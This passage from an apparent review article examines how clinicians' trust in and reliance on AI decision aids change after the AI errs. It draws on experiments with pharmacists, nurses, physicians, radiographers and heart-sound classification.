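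These figures mostly reflect the AI's errors rather than the effect of being interrupted. The pharmacists were usually right, so when the AI interrupted to disagree, it was usually wrong. Of the 1,031 interruptions in the analysis, 837 were mistakes. The comparison is fairer when limited to cases where the AI wrongly rejected a correct drug. In those cases, trust fell by 18 points after an interruption and 16 points when the advice was there from the start, a much smaller difference. Trust fell by only 11 points when the pharmacist had made the same mistake and the AI had silently agreed. This last figure comes from very few ratings, but it suggests that people blame an AI less for an error they also made.

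In both experiments, the researchers chose photographs that would make the aid err far more often than the real model, which is about 98.5% accurate. In a pharmacy, the aid might err once or twice in 100 checks. Each error would be more surprising, and Kim and colleagues accept that errors might then affect trust differently.

### A drop that came before the feedback

An AI that is wrong about half the time gives a better test of whether errors affect trust more than successes do. If their effects were equal, trust would stay roughly level, and any extra effect of errors would lower it. Choudhury and colleagues' experiment came close to this condition, with 11 of the 21 recommendations wrong.

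The researchers recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians through a paid online panel. Each participant read short descriptions of patients with common complaints, together with the AI's diagnosis and recommendation. The researchers had drafted these with GPT-4 and had a physician check them. Participants accepted or rejected the recommendation and gave the three ratings that make up the trust score, each from 1 to 7. They learned whether the AI had been correct only after submitting these answers. They gained 10 points for accepting correct advice or rejecting wrong advice, and otherwise lost 10.

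The ratings differ from the pharmacists' ratings in scope and timing. Each concerned a single recommendation, whereas the pharmacists rated the AI as a whole. Participants gave each rating before they received feedback on that case, so it could reflect only what they had learned from earlier cases and their opinion of the advice on the screen.

Average trust had fallen by the fifth case, where the AI made its first error, even though nobody had yet told the participants of any mistake. In series A, it rose from 5.04 in the first case to 5.38 in the fourth, then dropped to 3.56 in the fifth. In series B, which used different patients, it was 4.80 in the first case and 3.54 in the fifth. Participants had been told that the AI was right in all four earlier cases, so they must have become suspicious of the advice itself or found the fifth case unusually hard to judge.

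The 1.8-point fall in series A was larger than one would expect from a typical error. Over the whole experiment, participants rated wrong recommendations 0.77 points lower than correct ones, after adjustment for factors such as position and difficulty. The wrong advice in the fifth case may have been especially easy to recognise as wrong. It may also have looked worse because it followed four good recommendations, which would be a carry-over effect from the AI's earlier success. Because the cases came in a fixed order, the experiment can't separate these explanations.

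The sixth case was the first in which participants could respond to being told that the AI was wrong. But the advice in that case was also wrong, so a low rating could reflect the feedback, the advice or both. The researchers could have learned much more about the effect of the feedback by giving half of the participants a correct recommendation in the sixth case.

### Half of the wrong advice was accepted

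Participants accepted 374 of the 748 wrong recommendations, or half. Choudhury and colleagues describe this as a possible gap between trust and reliance, because participants trusted the wrong advice less but still often followed it. They add that the averages can't show whether any participant recognised an error before accepting it.

The gap is smaller than it first appears. The study's statistical model predicts that a nurse judging one of the easier cases midway through series A would typically rate correct advice about 4.8 and wrong advice about 4.0, which is the exact middle of the scale. People who are on average undecided about a recommendation, and who have to accept or reject it, might well accept it about half the time. It is more worrying that they were still undecided about advice that was wrong.

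Participants were repeatedly told that the AI had been wrong, and they lost points whenever they accepted its wrong advice, but this feedback also didn't clearly help them reject later errors. At the first error, 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted the wrong advice. Across later errors, they accepted it in 346 of 680 answers (51%). The later cases may have been harder, so this doesn't show that people became less careful.

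Participants still accepted most of the correct advice. They rejected 112 of the 680 correct recommendations, about one in six. That figure is probably too high, because series B had a 45-second limit and the researchers counted 50 unrecorded answers as rejections, 26 of them to correct advice. Without the unrecorded answers, the rejection rate falls to 13%. At the seventeenth case, when both series returned to correct advice after an error, 53 of the 68 participants (78%) accepted it, slightly below the 84% for all correct recommendations. There is little sign here of algorithm aversion, although this AI was wrong so often that considerable reluctance would have been justified.

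The sample limits how far these figures apply to doctors. Nurses don't ordinarily diagnose patients and choose treatments on their own, and the task may have been so unfamiliar to some participants that accepting the AI's answer was the easiest way to complete it. The researchers also took participants' word that they were nurses or physicians.

### Did trust wear away?

Across both series together, trust fell by an average of 0.027 points per case, or about half a point between the first case and the last. It fell by 0.056 points per case in series A, or more than a full point over the series, but didn't fall in series B.

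Choudhury and colleagues therefore reject the idea that trust always erodes as people encounter more errors. They can't say why results differed between the series, because the patients, the positions of the later errors and the time limit all differed too. Participants' experience also differed despite random assignment, with 25 of 34 in series B having more than ten years, compared with 13 of 34 in series A.

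The results don't fit a simple rule in which each error lowers trust several times as much as each success raises it. Under that rule, 11 errors and 10 successes should have lowered trust quickly in both series. This supports the view that the lopsided changes in the pharmacists' trust came partly from how seldom their aid was wrong. The support is limited because the nurses and physicians rated each recommendation on its merits, so someone who had lost faith in the system could still give a plausible recommendation a good rating.

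The level trust in series B isn't reassuring, because well-calibrated trust would have fallen as participants received feedback. The AI was wrong in 11 of 21 cases, and a participant who rejected all of its advice would have scored more points than one who accepted all of it.

Choudhury and colleagues also tested whether trust in one case was related to trust in the next. When the previous rating was one point higher, the current one was on average 0.27 points higher (β = 0.266, 95% confidence interval 0.210 to 0.322). People may carry an impression of the AI from case to case, but the researchers decline to call the relationship causal, because one person's ratings tend to resemble each other anyway. Some people rate most things highly, and some have a settled view of AI that a few cases won't change. The model gives each participant a separate baseline to allow for this, but models of this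 type can still attribute part of a person's usual level to their previous rating.

More basically, this number can't show what happens after people learn of an error, because participants gave the previous rating, like the current one, before the feedback on its own case. A participant could have rated a wrong recommendation highly, learned that it was wrong, and approached the next case with much less trust, but their previous rating in the model would still be high. A direct test would check whether ratings were lower right after the researchers marked a recommendation wrong, and the model as Choudhury and colleagues describe it has no term for that.

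### The evidence for a "trust collapse"

The scoping review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* describes the effect of errors in much stronger terms. It says that studies have documented "trust collapse after exposure to errors or fallibility", with significant declines even when performance stayed within expected bounds. Neither of the two studies it cites supports this claim well.

Festor and colleagues report no ratings of trust after an AI error in their Imperial experiment. Doctors stopped most of the unsafe recommendations, but that doesn't show whether they trusted the system less, because a doctor can stop one dangerous dose and still think well of the system that recommended it.

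The other study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), does include trust ratings. It surveyed 40 radiographers and 54 student radiographers online. Each participant looked for abnormalities in three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand, picked at random from a set of 21. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI, followed by the AI's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage. On a scale from 0 to 5, the radiographers' average trust fell from 3.9 at the start to 3.2 at the end, and the students' fell from 4.1 to 3.4.

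The fall of 0.7 points is noticeable, but it isn't a collapse. Participants gave the first rating before they had seen any of the AI's work, so it measured what they expected of the AI. Sixteen of the 94 participants gave no final rating, so the true fall may be larger or smaller, depending on whether they liked the AI less or more than the others did. Rainey and colleagues don't test whether the fall was statistically significant.

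The AI's errors also may not have caused the fall. The AI was right on 12 of the 21 examinations, but nobody told the participants which ones. With three examinations each, about one participant in six would have seen no errors, and the researchers don't compare those people with the rest. Some participants may have disliked the heatmaps, which reduced participants' accuracy on examinations that contained an abnormality. Others may have noticed mistakes for themselves.

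The reviewers' remark about performance within expected bounds doesn't fit this study either, because Rainey and colleagues say their AI performed poorly on these images. It misread 9 of the 21 examinations, so the initial average trust of 4 out of 5 was too high, and the lower ratings at the end were better calibrated.

### A dip at the error, and perhaps a lasting fall

There is fairly strong evidence that trust falls immediately after clinicians are told that the AI was wrong. In two experiments, one of which used a random order of cases, pharmacists lowered their ratings right after learning of an error. The nurses and physicians also rated wrong advice lower, but they did so before anyone marked it wrong. Their results are therefore evidence that they suspected the advice, and add little about the effect of being told.

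Much of the dip must have been temporary, at least among the pharmacists. In the 2025 experiment, their trust averaged at least 70 out of 100 over a session with 18 errors. If each error had permanently lowered it by 16 points, the 2026 average, it would have fallen from 80 to zero after five errors. Correct advice must have restored much of the lost trust, but neither team reports how many correct recommendations this took, or how trust at the end of a session compared with trust at the start.

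A smaller lasting loss of trust remains possible. Trust declined in series A and among Rainey and colleagues' participants, but not in series B. Because none of the experiments had a comparison group that received only correct advice, the researchers cannot separate the effect of errors from that of the particular cases or of time in any of these groups.

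## Do clinicians notice a failing AI system when no one marks its errors?

The pharmacists, nurses and physicians in the feedback experiments learned immediately after each case whether the AI had been right. Clinicians at work rarely get this feedback, so wrong advice can lower their trust only if they notice or suspect an error.

Suspicion alone can lower people's ratings of AI advice. Participants in the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues gave wrong recommendations lower ratings before anyone marked them wrong. But some errors give a clinician very little reason for suspicion. When a system fails to warn about a patient who is getting worse, the screen looks the same as it would for a patient who is well. *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 framework for evaluating clinical AI, uses the term "AI Omission Trust" for the tendency to treat a missing alert or a low risk score as reassurance.

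### Late, noisy or absent feedback

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, give several reasons why people rarely find out whether an AI's advice was right. The outcome may come too late to learn from, depend on many other things, or never come at all. All of these apply to medicine. A patient with sepsis can die despite getting the right dose of fluid, or recover despite getting the wrong one. A heart murmur missed today may cause no trouble for years, and by then the patient may be seeing another doctor.

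The feedback doctors do get is also lopsided. If an AI system labels a healthy heart abnormal and the doctor agrees, the patient has an ultrasound scan, which reveals the false alarm. If the system labels a diseased heart normal and the doctor agrees, nobody orders a scan. Doctors will therefore hear more about false alarms than about missed disease, which is usually the more dangerous error.

Jones and colleagues tested how much feedback matters, though not with clinicians. In their first two experiments, psychology students answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. The chatbot was right about all of the first four questions for some students and wrong about all four for others. Across all the experiments, people who got feedback followed the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable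 one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people followed the unreliable chatbot at least as often as the reliable one.

The students had a reasonable chance of noticing the unreliable chatbot's errors, because they had felt very sure of their answers to the first four questions. But two of those answers were wrong, and the chatbot agreed with both, which may have made it seem trustworthy.

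### Forty heart sounds

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied the same problem with 48 medically trained participants. They call their participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents (who practise under supervision) and 11 were more experienced doctors.

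Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds, saw two visual displays of each, and classified each as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that it became less accurate with every block of ten sounds. In the procedure they describe, participants never learned the correct answers.

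Each block contained five normal and five abnormal sounds. Participants rated their confidence in each classification from 1 to 5. After every fifth sound, they also rated their agreement with "I trust the system" on a five-point scale. Schlicker and colleagues give exact averages for the first and last blocks and show those for the middle two in a graph.

| Block | AI accuracy | False alarms | Missed abnormal sounds | Participants' accuracy with AI | Decision confidence | Trust in the AI |
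|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 0 | 81% | 3.39 | 3.40 |
| 2 | 60% | 3 | 1 | Above 60% | In graph | In graph |
| 3 | 50% | 3 | 2 | Above 50% | In graph | In graph |
| 4 | 0% | 5 | 5 | 58% | 3.04 | 3.03 |

Participants caught some of the AI's errors, since from the second block onwards they were more accurate than the AI. But in those blocks they were less accurate than people working without it. This comparison uses the half of participants who classified each sound on their own before they saw the advice. The accuracy of those first answers did not change significantly from block to block.

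Trust fell by only 0.37 points. In the last block, where the AI was wrong about every sound, the average rating was still almost exactly "neutral".

After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly whether it had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed lower reliability. These numbers are slightly uncertain because two researchers had to interpret free-text answers and at first agreed only moderately on how to classify them.

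Surprisingly few participants noticed, given how often they overruled the AI. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong in the last block, so participants disagreed with it whenever they classified a sound correctly. They therefore rejected its advice on 58% of those sounds, compared with at most 29% in the first block. Most of them had at least doubled their rate of disagreement without reporting that anything was wrong with the system.

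Average trust could have fallen because many participants lost a little trust or because a few lost a lot. If only the 18 who noticed the decline had lost trust, their ratings would have fallen by about one point on average. The main paper doesn't compare their ratings with those of the other 30, so it doesn't show how much the loss of trust depended on consciously noticing the decline.

### Judging first did not help

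The participants who classified each sound before seeing the advice were following a cognitive forcing strategy, a procedure that makes people think a case through for themselves. Schlicker and colleagues expected the strategy to help participants catch errors and adjust their trust, but it did neither. Trust fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. When asked, 8 of the 24 participants who judged first said they had noticed the system's decline, compared with 10 of the 24 who saw the advice first.

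In the last block, the participants who judged first were right on about 52% of the sounds, and the others on about 65%. Individuals varied widely, so this is weak evidence that judging first did harm. A simple comparison of the two averages gives a 95% confidence interval from 27 points worse to 2 points better, which makes a large benefit in that block unlikely.

These participants had already judged each sound, and their unaided accuracy was holding up, so to end at 52% they must have given up correct answers after seeing the AI's wrong ones. The Imperial doctors had also committed themselves before seeing the advice, yet they stopped most of the unsafe doses. The type of advice may explain much of the difference, because a dose eight times too high looks wrong to any intensive care doctor, while the word "normal" looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

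### Did participants doubt themselves before the AI?

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's stated accuracy led participants to question their own judgement rather than the system. Their best evidence is that participants who judged first became less confident in their unaided answers, even though those answers were no less accurate than before.

Self-doubt was reasonable at the start. Suppose a doctor can classify 75% of heart sounds correctly without help, believes that the AI is right 96% of the time, and has no reason to think that the two tend to make mistakes on the same sounds. The AI would be right and the doctor wrong on 24% of sounds (0.96 × 0.25), and the doctor would be right and the AI wrong on 3% (0.75 × 0.04). The AI would then be right in 24 of every 27 disagreements, or 89%, so a doctor who believed the briefing should usually defer to the AI.

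The same doctor would expect to disagree with the AI on about 2.7 sounds in each block of ten. At the AI's real accuracy, the expected numbers for the four blocks were 3, 4.5, 5 and 7.5. The increase in the second and third blocks is small enough to be bad luck or a run of difficult recordings. By the fourth block, chance is no longer a plausible explanation, but a doctor could still blame their own hearing, because a disagreement doesn't show which of them is wrong.

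Self-doubt would also help explain why participants kept following the advice. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) describes a hypothesis that people rely on a system when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. Among Schlicker and colleagues' participants, self-confidence fell about as much as trust, so the difference between them may hardly have changed, although the two scales aren't directly comparable.

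The evidence that confidence fell before trust is weaker. Confidence was significantly lower by the third block and trust only by the fourth, so Schlicker and colleagues describe confidence as declining faster, though they call their interpretation tentative. But participants rated their confidence ten times in each block and their trust only twice, which probably made the confidence averages more precise and a small fall easier to detect.

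The two ratings may also overlap. Choudhury and colleagues point out that people who lack self-confidence may report lower trust in an AI because they doubt they can use it safely. Self-doubt could therefore explain some of the small fall in trust among the heart-sound participants.

### One order, and a mismatch at the end

All participants met the four blocks in the same order, and only the order of the sounds within each block varied, so position effects could have contributed to any of the changes. They are unlikely to explain the fall in accuracy, since unaided accuracy stayed stable, but they could easily affect ratings of confidence and trust. A comparison group whose AI stayed at 90% throughout would have shown how much the ratings drift without a change in the AI's performance.

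Such drift is plausible. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* reports an experiment in which the reliability of an automated aid changed from block to block. Trust fell in both groups and did not follow those changes. However, participants received feedback on their performance, so the comparison is loose.

In the last block, Schlicker and colleagues also deliberately paired the sound of one recording with the picture of another, to give participants an extra sign that the system was malfunctioning. The mismatch doesn't seem to have made the task much harder, because participants who judged before seeing the advice were about as accurate as in earlier blocks. But it could have made participants less confident and more willing to accept the advice. It could also have lowered trust directly. Trust was significantly lower than at the start only in this block,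 so the drop might be a reaction to the visible glitch and have little to do with the wrong advice. Still, the mismatch makes it more striking that 30 of the 48 participants reported no loss of reliability even when asked.

### Physicians who saw every outcome

Clinicians should find errors more easily when they see what happens to the patient. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments, one with 105 physicians who had an average of 13 years of experience and one with 118 who had an average of 11.

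The physicians imagined treating an invented disease with an unproven drug. They saw 60 patients one at a time. The only information they had about each patient was an AI's classification of the patient as "highly" or "lowly" sensitive to the drug. They decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered. Nobody told them that the classification was meaningless and that the drug's effect was the same in both groups of 30.

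In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. The drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, so the correct answer on the researchers' 0-to-100 effectiveness scale was 50. In the second experiment, 70% of both treated and untreated patients recovered, so the correct answer was 0.

The next table shows how many patients in each group of 30 the average physician treated, how many recoveries the programmed rates would then produce, and how effective the physicians judged the drug to be.

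| Experiment and AI label | Treated | Treated and recovered | Untreated | Untreated and recovered | Judged effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, highly sensitive | 26.8 (89%) | 18.8 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 69.5 |
| 1, lowly sensitive | 16.7 (56%) | 11.7 | 13.3 | 2.7 | 51.0 |
| 2, highly sensitive | 23.5 (78%) | 16.4 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 67.6 |
| 2, lowly sensitive | 11.0 (37%) | 7.7 | 19.0 | 13.3 | 47.2 |

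In both experiments, the physicians gave the drug much more often to patients with the "highly sensitive" label and believed that it worked better for those patients. In the first experiment, each physician left about 13 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated, and treating them would have produced six or seven more recoveries. In the second, the drug had no effect, but the physicians still came to believe that it worked.

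At the end of the first experiment, the physicians rated the AI's classification 3.65 out of 5 for reliability, between "neutral" and "somewhat reliable". They had not rated it at the start, so their trust may have fallen from a higher level. There was no sign that physicians who considered the AI less reliable paid less attention to its labels when deciding whom to treat.

Vinas and colleagues had no group that received the same labels from a human source, so their experiments don't show that physicians defer to AI in particular. The same team's earlier paper, *The combined effect of patient classification systems and availability of resources* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2025), reported a similar pattern among internet users and psychology students in experiments that did not attribute the classification to an AI.

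### How treatment choices distort the evidence

A physician who follows wrong labels can make them look right. In the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recovered, compared with about 14 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" ones, entirely because more of the "highly sensitive" patients got the drug. To notice the error, a physician has to compare only the treated patients, who recovered at the same 70% rate in both groups.

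When physicians treat nearly everyone in a group, they also lose the comparison that would show what the drug does. In the first experiment, the average physician left only three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, far too few to estimate how many would have recovered without the drug. In the second, overall recovery was the same in both groups, but physicians saw "highly sensitive" patients recover after treatment about 16 times and "lowly sensitive" patients only about 8 times. People who pay attention mainly to treated patients who get better will conclude that the drug works, and works best in the group they treat most.

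The correlations fit this explanation. Physicians who gave more doses to "lowly sensitive" patients also judged the drug more effective for them (r = 0.40 in the first experiment and 0.57 in the second). But believing that the drug worked could instead have led physicians to use it more.

The 2025 experiments give better evidence about the direction. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a tight or a generous budget, though both were large enough to treat everyone. People with a tight budget gave fewer doses to the supposedly less sensitive patients and then judged the drug less effective for them. Statistically, the difference in doses accounted for the budget's effect on these judgements.

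The classification must have influenced people's beliefs directly, as well as through distorted evidence. In the first of the 2025 experiments, people with a generous budget treated both groups at similar rates and so saw similar evidence about each. They still judged the drug less effective for the group with the less favourable label.

Physicians were reasonable to defer somewhat to the labels, because even a perfect tally could not have ruled out a modest real difference in sensitivity. With about 27 treated patients in one group and 17 in the other, chance alone typically produces a gap of about 14 percentage points between the two recovery rates. Their belief that the useless drug worked is harder to justify. The average physician saw 11 treated and 19 untreated "lowly sensitive" patients, who recovered at the same rate, yet rated the drug's effectiveness for such patients at 47.

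That rating may partly reflect a misunderstanding. The ratings for "highly sensitive" patients, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some physicians may have rated how often patients recovered on the drug instead of how much it improved their chances. This would explain much of the overestimate, but not why physicians gave lower ratings for the other group, whose treated patients recovered just as often.

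### Would clinical knowledge have caught the errors?

Doctors usually catch errors by drawing on what they know about the disease, the drug and the patient. Vinas and colleagues deliberately removed all of this, and they accept that doing so limits how far their results apply to practice. They also point out that a physician facing an unknown disease may defer to the system because that is sensible. They did not tell participants whether anyone had validated the AI, so participants probably assumed it had been.

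Studies of doctors working with more realistic cases give this objection some support. *Nothing works without the doctor*, an interview study of physicians who had tried a risk-prediction AI system, found that many preferred to make their own assessment first and then use the system to question it. When they could no longer follow the system's reasoning, they often went back to their own view. Physicians also expect to behave this way. According to the review *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, 18 studies found that most respondents (64% to 86%) thought physicians who disagreed with an AI would follow their own judgement or consult a senior colleague.

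Physicians' predictions about their own behaviour are weak evidence of what they will do, and both of these responses require them to recognise a disagreement and take their own judgement seriously. The heart-sound experiment partly tests whether they do. Its participants heard real recordings and could use their training, and many still deferred to wrong advice. But they had no other information about the patient, nearly half reported no professional experience, and on average they rated their own skill at listening to hearts as moderate.

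Older studies are harder to dismiss as artificial because the physicians were doing a familiar kind of task and could apply everything they knew about it. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites research in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule incorrect computer advice in 33% to 48% of cases. It also cites a study of electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, in which physicians who received occasional wrong advice became far less accurate than they were without help.

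Clinical knowledge therefore probably protects patients best against advice that contradicts something the doctor is sure of, such as the normal dose range. It gives less protection when the case is ambiguous and the wrong answer is plausible. It also doesn't help much with detecting a gradual decline, which requires counting errors over many patients. If a system's error rate rises from 4% to 10%, a doctor who uses it for 20 patients should expect about one extra error, and may not recognise it. A hospital that checks 500 of the system's results against later scans should find about 50 errors instead of 20. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers, who can monitor a system across many patients, should share responsibility for detecting malfunctions.

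## Does an error change later reliance, and does its timing matter?

A clinician who trusts an AI system less after a bad recommendation may still use it in the same way for the next patient. Researchers therefore need to know whether trust after one case predicts behaviour in the next, whether seeing errors makes people use a system less, and whether an early error has a larger effect than a late one. Doctors took part in two useful studies of the link between trust and reliance, but the participants in experiments that vary the number or timing of errors were students, online workers and other non-clinicians.

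### From a trust rating to the next decision

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, recruited 20 medical doctors through Prolific, a website for paid study participants. They discarded anyone's data if their unaided diagnoses were close to guesswork, in case they had lied about being a doctor. Each doctor read about 30 synthetic patients and chose one of four diagnoses for each. The doctor then saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage, and gave a final answer. After learning the correct diagnosis, the doctor rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Two groups of 30 laypeople followed the same steps with school science questions.

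The doctors' simulated AI was right about 71% of the time, while the doctors alone were right 74% of the time. Srinivasan and Thomason checked whether people switched when their first answer differed from the AI's. People switched more often when they had given a higher trust rating after the previous case, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.95 in the three groups. When their trust was high, doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

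The correlations overstate how well a rating predicts a single decision. Srinivasan and Thomason grouped the decisions by trust rating, so they correlated at most 11 averages, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions. They also pooled everyone's answers. Suppose one doctor always rates the AI 9 and accepts half of its advice, while another always rates it 3 and accepts a tenth. Their averages would correlate perfectly, even though neither doctor's trust or behaviour changed. Comparing each doctor's decisions at different levels of trust would have been a better test of whether a fall in trust changes reliance.

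The doctors' percentages also come from few decisions. If the doctors and the AI made their mistakes independently, the 20 doctors would have disagreed with wrong advice about 150 times in total, and trust was high in only some of those cases.

An AI's recent errors are a weak guide to how much a particular person trusts it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to predict people's trust ratings from what had happened so far in the session. The AI's accuracy over the last five cases correlated with trust at only about 0.35, and their best model reached 0.51. People probably start with different levels of trust and react differently to the same mistake.

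The researchers also checked whether asking for a rating after every case changes behaviour. Among people answering science questions, those who gave ratings switched to the AI's answer 48.6% of the time, compared with 49.9% for those who gave none.

People with low trust in an AI may still accept its correct advice if it gives reasons. In other groups of participants, including doctors, the AI gave reasons for its answer whenever the person's trust had fallen below 5. When trust was low, these people rejected correct advice 13% to 31% less often than people who saw no reasons, depending on the task. Some of the benefit may have come from the extra time, since people who saw the reasons had to wait 15 seconds before answering. When the AI gave its reasons in every case, doctors' final decisions became less accurate.

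### Low trust and a weight of one third

In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems*, Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues (2023) found that doctors can report little trust in a system and still let it influence them. They asked 32 anaesthetists and intensive care doctors in Vienna to estimate the chance of survival for 59 critically ill patients, using real hospital records. The doctors made an estimate, saw the system's estimate and then gave a final one. They also decided whether to admit each patient to intensive care or give palliative care, assuming beds were short.

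At the end, the doctors rated their trust in the software at a median of 4 out of 10. The median weight of advice was 0.33, which means moving a third of the way from their own estimate towards the system's. This is consistent with low trust, although Laxar and colleagues call the weight high. A doctor who thought the system was as accurate as they were, and that it made different mistakes, should have moved halfway. Moving a third of the way makes sense for a doctor who thinks the system's squared errors are, on average, twice as large as their own.

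The median also doesn't show that the doctors ignored the advice completely in 30% of cases and typically moved their estimates about halfway towards it in the rest. A doctor with little trust in the system could therefore have ignored it often but given its estimate the same weight as their own whenever they used it.

The median change was only 4 percentage points towards the advice, but even a change this small could affect whether a patient was admitted to intensive care. When the doctor estimated a patient's chance of survival at about 50%, the chance of admission was also about 50%. Each extra point of estimated survival multiplied the odds of admission by 1.16, so adding 4 points would raise that patient's chance of admission to about 64%.

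Doctors who reported more trust also gave the advice more weight (r = 0.56). This correlation compares different doctors, so, like the pooled results from Srinivasan and Thomason, it doesn't show that a doctor who loses trust will rely on the system less. The doctors also rated their trust once, after the whole session, and some may have based that rating on how much they remembered using the advice.

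Another result suggests that trust can change without reliance changing. For each patient, the researchers randomly chose whether the doctor saw an explanation alongside the estimate, and told the doctors that the two displays came from different systems. Months later, doctors who still remembered the systems rated their trust in the one with explanations at 7 and in the other at 4. Yet they had given the two systems' estimates almost the same weight, 0.31 with explanations and 0.35 without. Ratings from memory may be unreliable, but the doctors' behaviour didn't show a difference of that size.

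Laxar and colleagues saw no change in the weight of advice over the 59 patients. They also found no sign of one kind of carry-over, in which an explanation for the first patient changes how doctors respond to later explanations. Neither result shows how an error affects later reliance, because the researchers didn't deliberately include wrong advice or tell the doctors which patients had survived.

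### Do people use a system less after seeing it err?

In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments on algorithm aversion, people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even if they had seen it outperform the human. They also lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

People who watch an algorithm perform see its successes as well as its errors, so these results don't show how much each error matters. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) varied the number of errors directly in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They randomly assigned 577 American adults to watch an AI tool make one, three or five errors in ten attempts to draw a diagram. The participants weren't selected for medical training.

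Each participant could then bid to use the tool, and would earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. They named the highest price they would pay, and the software drew a price at random. If the random price was no higher than their bid, they paid the random price and used the tool. People do best under this procedure by bidding what using the tool is worth to them.

| Errors in ten attempts | Value of a try at that success rate | Average bid |
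|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 cents | 27 cents |
| 3 | 35 cents | 24 cents |
| 5 | 25 cents | 21 cents |

The researchers assigned the errors at random, so we can conclude that more errors caused lower bids. But the effect was small. Between one error and five, the average bid fell by only 6 cents, while the value of a try fell by 20 cents. People bid less than the tool's record justified, especially when it had performed well, but they didn't overreact to additional errors. Some may have doubted their own ability to write instructions for the tool, which would have lowered bids in every group.

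Anthis and colleagues had no group that saw a perfect tool, so they can't tell how a first error affects later reliance. A first error could matter more than later ones because it shows that the tool can be wrong.

The researchers also expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, since a tool that fails at something simple seems unpredictable. The average bid was 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.16). For a clinician, an easy error might be a dose that no junior doctor would prescribe. Such an error might reduce trust in a system more than a debatable dose would, but this experiment gives little support for that.

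*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) includes an exploratory analysis of what happened after people trusted the AI on a prediction where it was less accurate than they would have been alone. They trusted it less on the next prediction, and those who lost trust then performed worse. Even so, seeing the outcomes generally increased both trust and performance over time, because the AI was usually the better forecaster.

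### Early and late errors

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested the effect of the timing of errors on people who knew about insects and people who didn't. The experienced participants had taken at least a year of university entomology courses, and the novices were mostly computing students. Each of the 111 people in the analysis looked at 40 pictures of insects and similar animals, each shown with a name supposedly from an AI and a coloured overlay marking the parts of the picture that had mattered. Of the 40 names, 19 were right and 21 were wrong. Half of the participants saw all the correct names first, and half saw all the wrong names first. They rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five pictures, and nobody told them which names were wrong.

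Experienced participants reported much less trust on average if they saw the errors first. Order made no clear difference to the novices, who trusted the system either way and overestimated its accuracy. Nourani and colleagues suggest that the novices couldn't recognise the errors.

The lower average trust isn't enough to show that first impressions distort people's judgement. The next table gives the share of correct names a participant would have seen by each rating.

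| Pictures seen | Correct names first | Wrong names first |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |
| 15 | 100% | 0% |
| 20 | 95% | 0% |
| 25 | 76% | 16% |
| 30 | 63% | 30% |
| 35 | 54% | 40% |
| 40 | 48% | 48% |

These percentages average 80% in the first group and 17% in the second. An unbiased person who kept a perfect tally would therefore report far less trust on average if the errors came first. But by the last picture the tallies are identical, so two such people, one from each group, should report the same trust.

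The change in trust over the session is better evidence of bias. If trust had matched a perfect running tally of the system's correct answers, it would have fallen by about 52 points among participants who saw the correct names first and risen by about 48 among those who saw the errors first. Experienced participants in the first group lost a lot of trust, but those in the second regained very little. One of them noticed that the system had improved, but said its earlier mistakes had been "too scandalous". The group that saw the errors first also gave lower estimates of the system's overall accuracy at the end. On a longer trust questionnaire, however, the difference between the two orders wasn't quite significant (p = 0.055).

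The 21 consecutive wrong answers in this experiment were an extreme case that would make most people give up on a system. Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024), in *The Trust Recovery Journey*, studied occasional errors in a system that otherwise performed well. Their 208 participants assessed 14 legal cases, giving an answer before and after seeing the AI's advice. Trust fell after both early and late errors, then recovered quickly. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered.

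A significant fall after early errors and a non-significant one after late errors don't prove that the two effects differ, but a difference would make sense. A system that makes its first error in the third case has been right in two cases out of three, while one that makes its first error in the thirteenth has been right in twelve out of thirteen. A sensible person would worry more about the first system. Kahr and colleagues likewise suggest that people who have seen good performance become more tolerant of errors.

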